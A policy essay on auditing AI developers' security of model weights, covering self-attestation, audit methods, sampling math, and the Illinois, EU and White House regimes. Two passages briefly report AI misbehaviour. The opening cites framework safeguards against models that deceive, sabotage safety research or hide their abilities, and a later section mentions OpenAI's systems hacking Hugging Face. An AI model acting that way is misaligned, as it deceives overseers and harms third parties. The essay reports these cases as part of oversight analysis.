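About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking it, though not over weight security. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released the week before. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

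OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and its tests indicated that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode responded that the wording didn't seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

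The California Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument was mainly about what OpenAI had promised rather than what it had done. Disputes over weight security could easily be about promises too. If someone stole a model from Meta, for instance, the company and its critics could disagree about what "heightened" access controls were supposed to include. A checker can reduce this risk by asking the developer to explain in writing what it means by such terms before anything goes wrong.

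The complaint centered on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* three and a half months after the complaint. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safety mitigations in the newer document, which would make a similar complaint harder to prove. But it also writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", so a critic could argue that the older promises still apply.

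Two other allegations fall outside SB 53. In the week California's governor signed the law, Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported a breach by xAI, but the law did not yet apply. The other allegation, in the online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, concerns weight security. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic committed to being highly protected against attackers including corporate espionage teams, and the post argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The policy also excludes some sophisticated insiders, so the two sides could disagree about whether it covers such an attack. Still, critics could make this argument only because Anthropic had named the attackers it meant to stop.

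### The case for relying on developers' statements

Self-attestation takes less staff time than an outside inspection, which would occupy the same engineers who protect the weights. It also keeps security details inside the company. An outside examiner who learns where every copy is stored and which defenses are weak becomes a target too, and may be easier to hack than the developer. Self-attestations are also quick to update. An engineer who discovers a flaw can replace the faulty control the same day, and the company can publish the change within 30 days without asking anyone's permission. Anthropic adds that a legal duty to publish stops companies from quietly abandoning their practices as models become more capable or competition intensifies.

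The argument about speed is the most persuasive of these, because attackers adapt faster than regulators. Secrecy is a weaker objection in the EU, where signatories already share the details with the AI Office, so the risk there depends on how well the office protects them. Cost is also a weaker objection for companies as large as those the state laws cover, and OpenAI and xAI already pay outsiders to examine their general security. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California's law to go beyond disclosure and mandate stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

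Developers' statements are most believable when they concern facts that many employees can see. If a company falsely claimed to encrypt its weights, dozens of engineers would know, and any of them could report it to the Attorney General. A claim that the company's defenses would stop a determined intelligence agency is less believable, because even its staff may not know whether it is true.

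## How an independent audit of weight security is carried out

In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether a developer does what the law or its own framework requires. The auditor checks the developer's claims against evidence such as access logs and test results. An external model evaluation, by contrast, tests the model itself, so evaluators could assess whether it helps people build weapons without learning where the developer keeps the weights.

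Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an annual audit, according to the law firm Cooley. The security audits that some developers already pay for follow much the same basic steps.

How far a reader can rely on an audit depends on which question the auditor answered. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which examines whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough. A company that promised to protect its weights with only a password, and did so, would pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

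### Agreeing on the scope and the criteria

The auditor and the developer first write down which models, sites and cloud providers the audit will cover, and over what period. The list of models needs the most care. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a developer may hold saved copies from partway through training, internal research models, previews for partners, and custom versions that run in a customer's data center. An accurate audit of the public chatbot alone could still miss the copy that is easiest to steal.

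A developer's auditor usually can't inspect a cloud provider's buildings. The auditor can rely on the provider's own audit report, or exclude the provider and disclose the exclusion, which accountants call a "carve-out". If every copy of the weights is in rented data centers, an audit with a carve-out could check the developer's passwords without checking the physical security of any building where the weights are stored.

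The auditor then needs criteria that a control can pass or fail. A promise to "restrict access to authorized staff" could become two criteria: the developer closes an account within 24 hours of its holder leaving, and a manager confirms every six months that each remaining holder still needs access. The criteria can come from the developer's framework, the Code's list of measures or RAND's benchmarks, and a pass means much more under some of these than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough for auditors. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers flag any promise too vague to test, so the company can make it more precise next time.

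### Checking design, then operation

Next, the auditor asks whether each control would work if everyone followed it. The auditor usually checks this with a walkthrough, which follows one case, such as a researcher's request for access to the weights, from start to finish. Two-person approval has a design flaw, however consistently staff follow it, if an administrator can approve their own request from a second account or if the rule covers the main storage system but not the backups.

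If a control's design is sound, the auditor checks whether it operated throughout a period, such as January to June. Asking staff gives the weakest evidence. Watching them work is better, inspecting records is usually better still, and repeating the control procedure independently is best.

The auditor should also take records directly from the live system, because a spreadsheet the developer prepared may leave things out. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) illustrates the danger of relying on what a developer supplies, though in a different kind of audit. It simulated a developer that passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another, and access to the model's internals was decisive for catching the substitution. An auditor of weight security has less need for access to the model's internals, but does need direct access to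 the permission system, the storage systems and the logs.

### What a sample of 59 accounts can find

Auditors often check a sample because checking everything would take too long. Suppose 300 accounts have access to the weights and the developer should have closed 15 of them, or 5%. The auditor picks 59 accounts at random and checks whether each holder still needs access.

Each pick has a 95% chance of landing on a legitimate account. Treating the picks as independent, the chance that all 59 are legitimate is 0.95^59, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one bad account is therefore 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%. (In practice the auditor wouldn't pick the same account twice, which raises the chance to about 97%.)

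The same sample is much less likely to include a bad account when there are fewer of them. If there are five, it misses all of them about a third of the time. If there is only one, it finds that account about 20% of the time (59/300). To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad account, the auditor would have to check 285 of the 300.

Sampling is therefore a good way to find widespread carelessness, but it often misses rare exceptions. A clean sample of 59 accounts supports the conclusion that fewer than 5% of all the accounts are bad. That might be good enough for expense claims, but a thief needs only one bad account. If the sample turns up a bad account, the auditor should find out why it stayed open, since the same cause may have left others open.

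For a list of 300 accounts, the auditor can often avoid the problem by having a computer compare every account with the personnel records. Sampling is more useful when checking each item requires human judgment, such as deciding whether a researcher's project really requires direct access. But as with the register of copies, neither method will find an account missing from the list.

Sampling is also a poor way to detect a theft that has already happened. If one of 20,000 file transfers during the period was a theft, a random sample of 59 would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Even if the sample included the theft, the auditor might see only an authorized employee using a valid account.

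### Attacking the defenses

A penetration test, in which hired hackers simulate an attack, can find the single weakness that a sample would probably miss. The hackers look for any way in, and they can combine several flaws that each seem minor. They might start from the public internet, an ordinary employee's laptop, or a server they assume an attacker already controls. The target should be a worthless file as large as the real weights, so a successful test doesn't create another copy of the weights to protect.

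How much a failed attack shows about a company's security depends on how much effort the attackers made. Three testers who work for two weeks put in six person-weeks. The Code's reference attacker, a team of about ten professionals working for several months, would put in about 130 person-weeks if "several" means three. A company that withstood the testers might therefore not withstand that team.

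Imitating a state is even harder. A commercial tester is unlikely to use an undisclosed software flaw worth millions of dollars on a routine test, and can't realistically spend years getting a colleague hired by the developer or tamper with chips before delivery. Testers can simulate the results of such operations, for instance by starting with an administrator's password. This shows what would happen after a state gained that access, but not how likely it is to gain it.

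### Writing the opinion

Auditors in other industries give either reasonable or limited assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states the conclusion positively, for example, "In our opinion, the controls over model weights operated effectively from 1 January to 30 June." For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less testing, often mainly interviews and document review, and states the conclusion negatively, for example, "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the controls were ineffective." An auditor could truthfully write this after examining very little.

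An auditor who finds a problem can approve everything except the faulty control, or conclude that the controls as a whole did not work. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor can decline to give an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditor draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a developer could get a better result by denying the auditor access to its least secure server.

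The paper also recommends that the audit report describe the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, and the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The board would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. That statement matters because developers want a say in what becomes public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

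### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 cover

SOC 2 is a type of report designed by the main professional body for American accountants. An accounting firm tests the company's controls against general criteria for security and, if the company chooses, other topics such as confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while the Type II reports that OpenAI and xAI cite also cover how the controls operated over a period. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee".

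To earn an ISO 27001 certificate, a company has to assess its risks, choose controls to address them, and keep reviewing both. The company itself sets the scope of its security management system and lists the controls it applies in a Statement of Applicability. A checker should ask for that statement as well as the certificate, and see whether the scope includes the systems that store weights.

Even if a developer's security controls work, a capable state may still be able to steal the weights. For example, an intelligence agency might be the only one to know of a flaw in the software that runs a training cluster. The developer might install every available update on time, close old accounts promptly and encrypt its disks. The auditor would correctly report that these controls worked, but the agency could still get in. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies an attacker that the defenses must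 withstand, whereas RAND's scale grades defenses by the attackers they can withstand.

The two standards also apply to companies of all kinds, so they don't require measures designed for weights, such as a cap on how much data can leave the cluster. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes conventional security audits as mature and widely adopted, but outside assessment of protections for model weights as far less developed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a newer product that combines SOC 2 with a certification called AIUC-1 and retests AI agents every quarter. It does not obviously fill this gap, because the added technical tests concern how agents behave, which is largely separate from who can copy their weights.

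### Proposals for graded audits

The most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says it aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with coauthors from dozens of organizations, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table applies them to weight security, using the paper's rough cost estimates.

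| Level | Time and cost | What it could show about weight security | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between the developer's policies and its documents | Differences between the documents and what staff do |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Basic failures of security controls in the areas examined | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
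| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Direct checks of all important security procedures; most concealment | Tampered monitoring tools or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, through unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL describes how confident a reader can be in the auditor's findings, while RAND's levels describe how strong the defenses are. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's defenses reach only SL2.

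The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-1 seems too weak for weight security. Auditors at that level rely mainly on using the model through its interface and on the company's written statements, and using a model reveals almost nothing about who can copy it. AAL-2 is better suited because auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they interview staff from several departments.

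According to the paper, as of January 2026 AAL-1 audits were already possible and AAL-2 audits could be ready by the middle of the year. The paper put AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits in 2027 at the earliest, and only with significant investment. One difficulty at the higher levels is proving that nothing is missing, since an employee could carry weights out of a data center on a USB stick. The paper suggests paying whistleblowers and developing better monitoring technology. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because even $5 million a year is only 1% of the revenue at which the state laws start to treat a developer as large.

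### How audits fail, and how to tell from the report

**The developer being audited chooses the scope.** After OpenAI's systems hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The investigation covered one incident and was not an audit of weight security, but a developer could impose similar terms on an auditor. Warning signs in an audit report are a scope that names products instead of storage systems, the omission of the main cloud provider, or an unexplained exclusion. A reader can compare the scope with the developer's public announcements and ask about any model or data center it omits.

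The client pays the auditor, and an auditor who depends on those fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as failures of auditors who earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees, but specialist AI auditors may struggle to stay below that because there are few frontier developers.

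IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a whistleblower's claim that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real scrutiny. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The audit firm KPMG warns that business ties between auditors and the makers of SOC 2 software can threaten auditors' independence.

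An auditor's dependence on its client is hard to see in the audit report. Readers can look for a statement of the auditor's fees and other services to the client, and should be wary if the auditor also helped design the controls. Other warning signs are a long report with no exceptions and descriptions of tests that match another client's report word for word. One remedy is to have someone other than the client pay the auditor, such as an insurer or a fund run by a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors research into these options but acknowledges that there is little evidence on how well they work.

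**There are too few qualified auditors.** The same paper estimates that organizations specializing in frontier AI safety evaluations employ only a few hundred people full-time. The shortage is probably less severe for weight security, because many companies already sell penetration tests. But Homewood and colleagues found that no type of firm has all the skills an audit needs. Security auditors know how to handle secrets but have little experience with frontier AI, while firms that evaluate AI models have the reverse problem. Two firms can work together, though it may then be unclear which is responsible for a mistake. Some firms also can't audit certain developers independently because of who owns them. Google, for example, owns Mandiant, one of the best-known security firms, so Mandiant couldn't independently audit Google.

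Demand for auditors is about to rise. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with standards for their internal controls to follow in January. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Desai, who runs a firm that sells such assessments, also complains that the underlying White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to do them. Signs of weak expertise include a report that doesn't name the people who did the technical work, or that lists only generic office-security tests and none specific to the clusters where models train.

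Some people distrust auditors because of their affiliations, not only because of money or skill. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The audit report should disclose such ties, but readers can also judge the evidence on its merits.

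An audit covers only a past period, so one that ended in June does not cover a data center that opened in July. The report should state its period so that readers can compare it with the dates on which the developer began training its current model or moved to new facilities. Companies sometimes cover the gap with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed since the audit, but this is usually only self-attestation. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each conclusion list the conditions on which it depends and lapse when those conditions change. For weight security, a new storage location or cloud provider would be a sensible reason to check again.

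### Could an auditor help a thief?

One argument for relying on developers' own statements is that what an auditor learns could reach a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers third parties in general, so it doesn't show how often auditors were to blame.

The developer can reduce the risk of leaks during an audit by keeping sensitive material on its own premises. Auditors would work in a review room on the company's computers, with no means of copying files out. The company could vet them as carefully as its own staff, log every file they open, and divide the work so that no single auditor sees the whole system. Auditors do not need a copy of the weights, because they can use settings and records to check that a file is encrypted and find out who can open it.

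This works well against the risk that auditors will take the weights, but less well against the risk posed by what they remember. An auditor who finds an unguarded server knows something valuable to a thief, even without writing it down. The developer should therefore fix serious flaws before the report circulates. These flaws existed before the audit, however, and a thief might have found them first. If the audit is competent and takes these precautions, the benefit of finding such flaws probably outweighs the added risk.

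The precautions can also make the audit worse, because a company that controls the room, the computers and the documents can limit what the auditor sees in many ways. One proposed solution is to give outsiders a longer-term place inside the company. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome this, and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for it. Escorts also limit what the auditor learns, though to a lesser degree, since an engineer may not mention a forgotten server while an escort is listening. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, and an escort can guard the documents without sitting in on the interviews.

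## Where the law requires an outside audit

Of the four laws, only Illinois's requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. California's law has no audit requirement, and New York's lawmakers dropped one from an earlier version of their bill. The EU Code calls for outside security reviews under certain conditions, but the developer largely decides for itself whether those conditions are met. Six companies have also made a voluntary promise to the White House to hire auditors.

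### What the Illinois auditor has to judge

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Suppose a company has already trained a large enough model and its revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so the company would qualify on 1 January 2029. It would need a published framework that day, but its audit duty would begin on 1 April.

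From then on, the developer must "annually retain" a third party. The Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for finishing the audit and did not specify what period it must cover. An auditor hired in January 2028 might report that autumn or in 2029. If the audit covered only the first weeks of 2028, it would show little about how the framework works in practice.

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the Act. That includes weight security, because Section 10 requires the framework to cover how the developer secures unreleased weights and requires the developer to comply with the framework. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to examine them.

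DLA Piper (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe the Illinois law as requiring audits of AI models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) more accurately describes an audit of the developer's compliance. An auditor could probably do everything the law requires without testing a model.

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
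- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority;
- who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had, and how the auditor managed them;
- the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

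The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material". Suppose a framework requires two people to approve every access to the weights, and the logs show that 40 of 10,000 accesses had only one approval. That is 99.6% compliance, which many auditors would call substantial. But the auditor should still find out what happened in those 40 cases before deciding whether they matter. A favorable report wouldn't fully protect the developer, because the state can fine a company that "fails to comply" with its framework, and that clause omits the word "substantially".

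### How a weak framework can pass

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. For example, a framework might let staff copy the weights if they have "a business need", and the company might decide that 900 people have one. If all 900 are on the approved list and each has a manager's note on file, the company has complied. Some of RAND's experts thought the number with access should be in the low tens, but the Illinois auditor has no duty to object to 900. The required recommendations are about improving the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", so following them could leave all 900 people with access.

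In Homewood and colleagues' terms, Illinois requires a compliance review, but most people care about adequacy, or whether the defenses are good enough. An ambitious auditor has some room to go further. "Internal controls" usually means the procedures a company uses to make sure it does what it is supposed to do, so the auditor could report that nobody checks whether the 900 people with access still need it. Section 10 also bans materially misleading statements. If a company claims in its framework that its defenses can stop state-backed thieves, the auditor has grounds to ask whether that claim is reasonable, which requires judging how good the defenses are.

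A developer can avoid that question by not naming an attacker in its framework. The audit gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague, because an auditor will now compare each specific promise with the logs. Illinois could have reduced this problem by requiring the auditor to compare the framework with a public benchmark, such as the Code's list of measures. The Act doesn't prevent an auditor from making that comparison anyway, and a report that includes it deserves more weight.

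### Who may do the audit

The developer chooses its auditor. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. This criticism is fair for the audit as a whole, but less so for weight security, because established security firms could do much of that auditing.

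The competence clause mentions safety expertise but not security expertise, so a firm with several AI safety researchers and nobody who has tested a data center's security could argue that it qualifies. The better reading is that competence "to perform the audit" includes security skills, because the auditor must examine weight security. But the state keeps no list of approved auditors, so an audit could begin before anyone settles the question.

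To keep the auditor independent, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the auditor's pay depend on the results. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. It also doesn't clearly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, so a firm that designed a company's access controls one year might be able to audit them the next.

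AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The conditions would bar evaluators from having other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate, and call for them to keep full editorial control over what they write. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organizations have signed the document.

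Another gap in the Illinois rules is that the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report. A developer that disliked an auditor's early findings could dismiss the firm before it delivered anything and hire another, and the Act wouldn't require it to tell anyone. American public companies, by contrast, must disclose a change of financial auditor. The Act's penalties also apply only to developers, so an auditor that signs a careless report risks its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit under other laws, but not a fine under the Act.

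### What the auditor sees and what everyone else sees

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. If the developer redacted the number of people who can access the weights from its public framework, the auditor can still see that number. It is less clear whether "materials" includes a login to the live permission system, since a developer could argue that the word means only documents. An auditor who accepted that reading would have to rely on documents the developer supplied, and should say so when describing the audit's methods in the report.

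To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. The strictest forms of these restrictions would conflict with the auditing standards the Act requires auditors to follow, since auditors ordinarily have to keep records that support their conclusions. A sensible compromise would be to keep the auditor's working papers in a locked room at the developer's offices, which the Act permits but doesn't require.

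Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". It must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. The auditor doesn't have to approve the summary. Readers could easily spot a misleading summary by comparing it with the report, unless the developer had redacted the relevant pages.

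The officials who enforce the law may see no more of the audit report than the public does. The Act lets them see the report on request, but "with redactions". If the auditor found 40 unexplained accesses to the weights, the developer could cite cybersecurity and remove the finding from the Attorney General's copy too. The Attorney General could reply that redactions have to be "necessary" and that hiding a flaw from a law enforcement office protects nobody. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, so the state could presumably demand it in a lawsuit. Legislators exempted any full reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so they seem to have expected it to obtain some.

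A developer may eventually avoid parts of the Illinois audit. The Act requires the state agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that a developer can follow instead of the state's rules. To qualify, the federal text must require independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", a phrase that doesn't mention weight security. The Act treats the developer as compliant only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so Illinois could argue that its own rules on weights still apply, but a developer could argue that they don't.

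### Outside security reviews under the EU Code

Appendix 4.5 of the Code lists ways for a signatory to make sure that its security measures work. One is independent external security reviews, which the developer needs "if internal expertise is inadequate" and "as appropriate". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, leaves out both conditions when it summarizes this item as "regular independent external security reviews", which makes the reviews sound compulsory.

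The first condition lets the developer judge whether its own staff are skilled enough. A company with a poor security team may be the least able to recognize that it has one. A company with 200 good security engineers could conclude that it never needs an outside review, and an official at the AI Office would struggle to prove otherwise without having inspected the company's security. The condition is reasonable in one respect, since a few developers probably employ better engineers than any firm they could hire. But even expert engineers are not independent of their employer, and they may know about an unguarded server and have orders to leave it until after the next release.

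"As appropriate" gives the developer further discretion over how often the reviews happen and how thorough they are. "Regular" sets no minimum frequency, so a review every three years might count.

The conditions also weaken a safeguard that applies to the Code's other security measures. A signatory that replaces a listed measure must justify the substitute in its Model Report. But a signatory that skips the outside review because it considers its own expertise adequate hasn't replaced anything, so it can argue that it has nothing to justify. The AI Office would then have to notice that there was no review and ask about it. It could usefully request the evidence behind the company's judgment of its own team, such as results from past simulated attacks.

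If a review takes place, Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to include any available report from it in the Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The AI Office therefore receives the findings without having to ask, although the developer's contract with the reviewer could require some of them to stay confidential. The measure applies to reviews under Appendix 4.5, so a developer that buys a SOC 2 report for its business customers could argue that the report is unrelated to that appendix and leave it out.

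Illinois requires an audit report but lets the developer redact it before officials read it. In the EU, a developer can often avoid commissioning a report, but if one exists, the AI Office is likely to see more of it than Illinois officials would.

### Outside tests of the model

The Code is much firmer about external model evaluations than about security reviews. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent outsiders test the model unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies, or the signatory has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. An official can check the first exception against test results for the two models and the second against a record of the search, rather than relying on the developer's opinion of itself. If no outsider tested the model, the signatory must explain in the Model Report which exception applies, but it has no matching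 duty to explain the lack of a security review.

Readers of Model Report summaries should therefore not mistake an "external evaluation" for an "external security review", though the two sound alike.

The AI Office has begun to develop standards for evaluators' independence and qualifications. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help. The office selected 20 organizations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July. The resulting report, which the office released on 21 October with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, discusses a system for scoring evaluators on both criteria. Evaluators should know the field they are testing, such as biology, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants generally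 liked the proposal but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The office said its views may change.

The scoring system covers people who test models, not the security reviewers in Appendix 4.5. The June call also excluded the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate a model. The independence criteria would suit security reviewers equally well, but the expertise criteria wouldn't, because an evaluator could earn a top score for measuring a model's knowledge of viruses without knowing how to find an unencrypted backup.

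### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers: controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is "morally binding", which means in practice that a company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment but no fine.

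The accord had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. A company that already pays an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report could perhaps meet the commitment to hire an auditor by extending that firm's contract.

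It is unclear whether these auditors will look at weight security. The best evidence is a Chinese financial news item, CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), which reports that the roadmaps will cover areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity. In AI policy, "cybersecurity" can mean protecting the developer's systems, including the weights, or stopping the model from helping users hack other people's systems. The second meaning seems at least as likely here, because the term appears alongside "biosecurity", which is about stopping misuse of the model. The roadmaps should show which meaning applies, and a checker can search them for mentions of weights, insiders or theft.

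California's ban on misleading statements might well apply if a signatory announced that its auditor had approved its protection of the weights when the auditor had never examined that protection.

### Proposals to license the auditors

Neither Illinois nor the White House has decided in advance which firms are fit to do these audits. A federal draft bill would create licensed verification bodies, and Virginia has been studying the same idea. Licensing would let a government set minimum qualifications, including in security, and revoke the license of a firm that signed careless reports, neither of which Illinois's law provides for.

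Even a licensed auditor could still test a company against the company's own weak framework unless the law also set a security standard. If developers kept choosing and paying their auditors, licensed firms would also have a reason to compete by being lenient. Credit-rating agencies in the United States had official recognition before the 2008 financial crisis, but they still gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed, and the issuers of those securities paid their fees.

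The table compares the outside checks that developers now face or have promised.

| Check | Who picks the outsider | Against what standard | Who sees the result | Does it cover weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer; neither may have a financial interest in the other | Section 10 of the Act, which for weights means the developer's own framework | The developer sees all of it; state officials and the public get a redacted copy | Yes, for unreleased weights |
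| Security review under Appendix 4.5 of the Code | The developer, if it decides that it needs one | The developer's Security Goal | The developer, and the AI Office as far as confidentiality obligations allow | Yes |
| External model evaluation under Appendix 3.5 of the Code | The developer; the AI Office is working on a scoring system | The Code's rules for evaluating models | The developer, and the AI Office as far as confidentiality obligations allow | No |
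| White House Accord | The developer, by 31 December 2026 | Apparently each company's own minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027 | The deadlines don't specify; a board committee is to review compliance | Unclear |

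## How regulators inspect and question developers

A regulator can question a developer about its weight security without waiting for an auditor. The EU's AI Office has the broadest powers. It can talk to a developer informally, demand documents and answers, examine a model from inside the developer's systems, and require changes. The Office used its formal powers for the first time in August 2026, and one of its main questions was how developers prevent theft of their models. Authorities in California, New York and Illinois depend much more on what developers report.

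### Informal dialogue

The AI Office usually starts by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which the European Commission describes in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* as the Office's first tool of choice. The Office has held them since August 2025, a year before it could compel developers to answer, and it planned to continue or even intensify them once it had that power.

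Officials can learn things in conversation that a document leaves out. Suppose a developer writes in its Model Report that two people must approve every access to the weights. An official can ask what happens when a training run crashes at 3 a.m. and the second approver is asleep. An engineer might then mention an emergency account that bypasses the rule. The people who drafted the report may not have known the account existed. But the developer decides who attends and what they show, and officials can do little except ask again if an answer is vague.

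Under the Act, the Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands information, access or measures. Before a demand for access, the dialogue can cover the developer's internal safeguards and procedures, which is broad enough to include weight security. The Office doesn't have to hold a dialogue, so a developer can't insist on one before answering a formal request.

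### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (RGPD, *Article 91*). Because Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity, the Commission can use this power to request the register of all copies of the weights, the last two access reviews, or the results of simulated attacks.

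A useful question would be "How many accounts, human and automated, could read the full weights of this model on 1 September, and how did you count them?" This would tell the Office more than "Do you restrict access to the weights?", which a developer can answer with a simple yes. The Office can also put the same question to several developers. If most of them report a few dozen accounts and one reports 900, officials know which developer to examine more closely. Each reply is still self-attestation, though the risk of a fine makes it more credible than a claim in a blog post.

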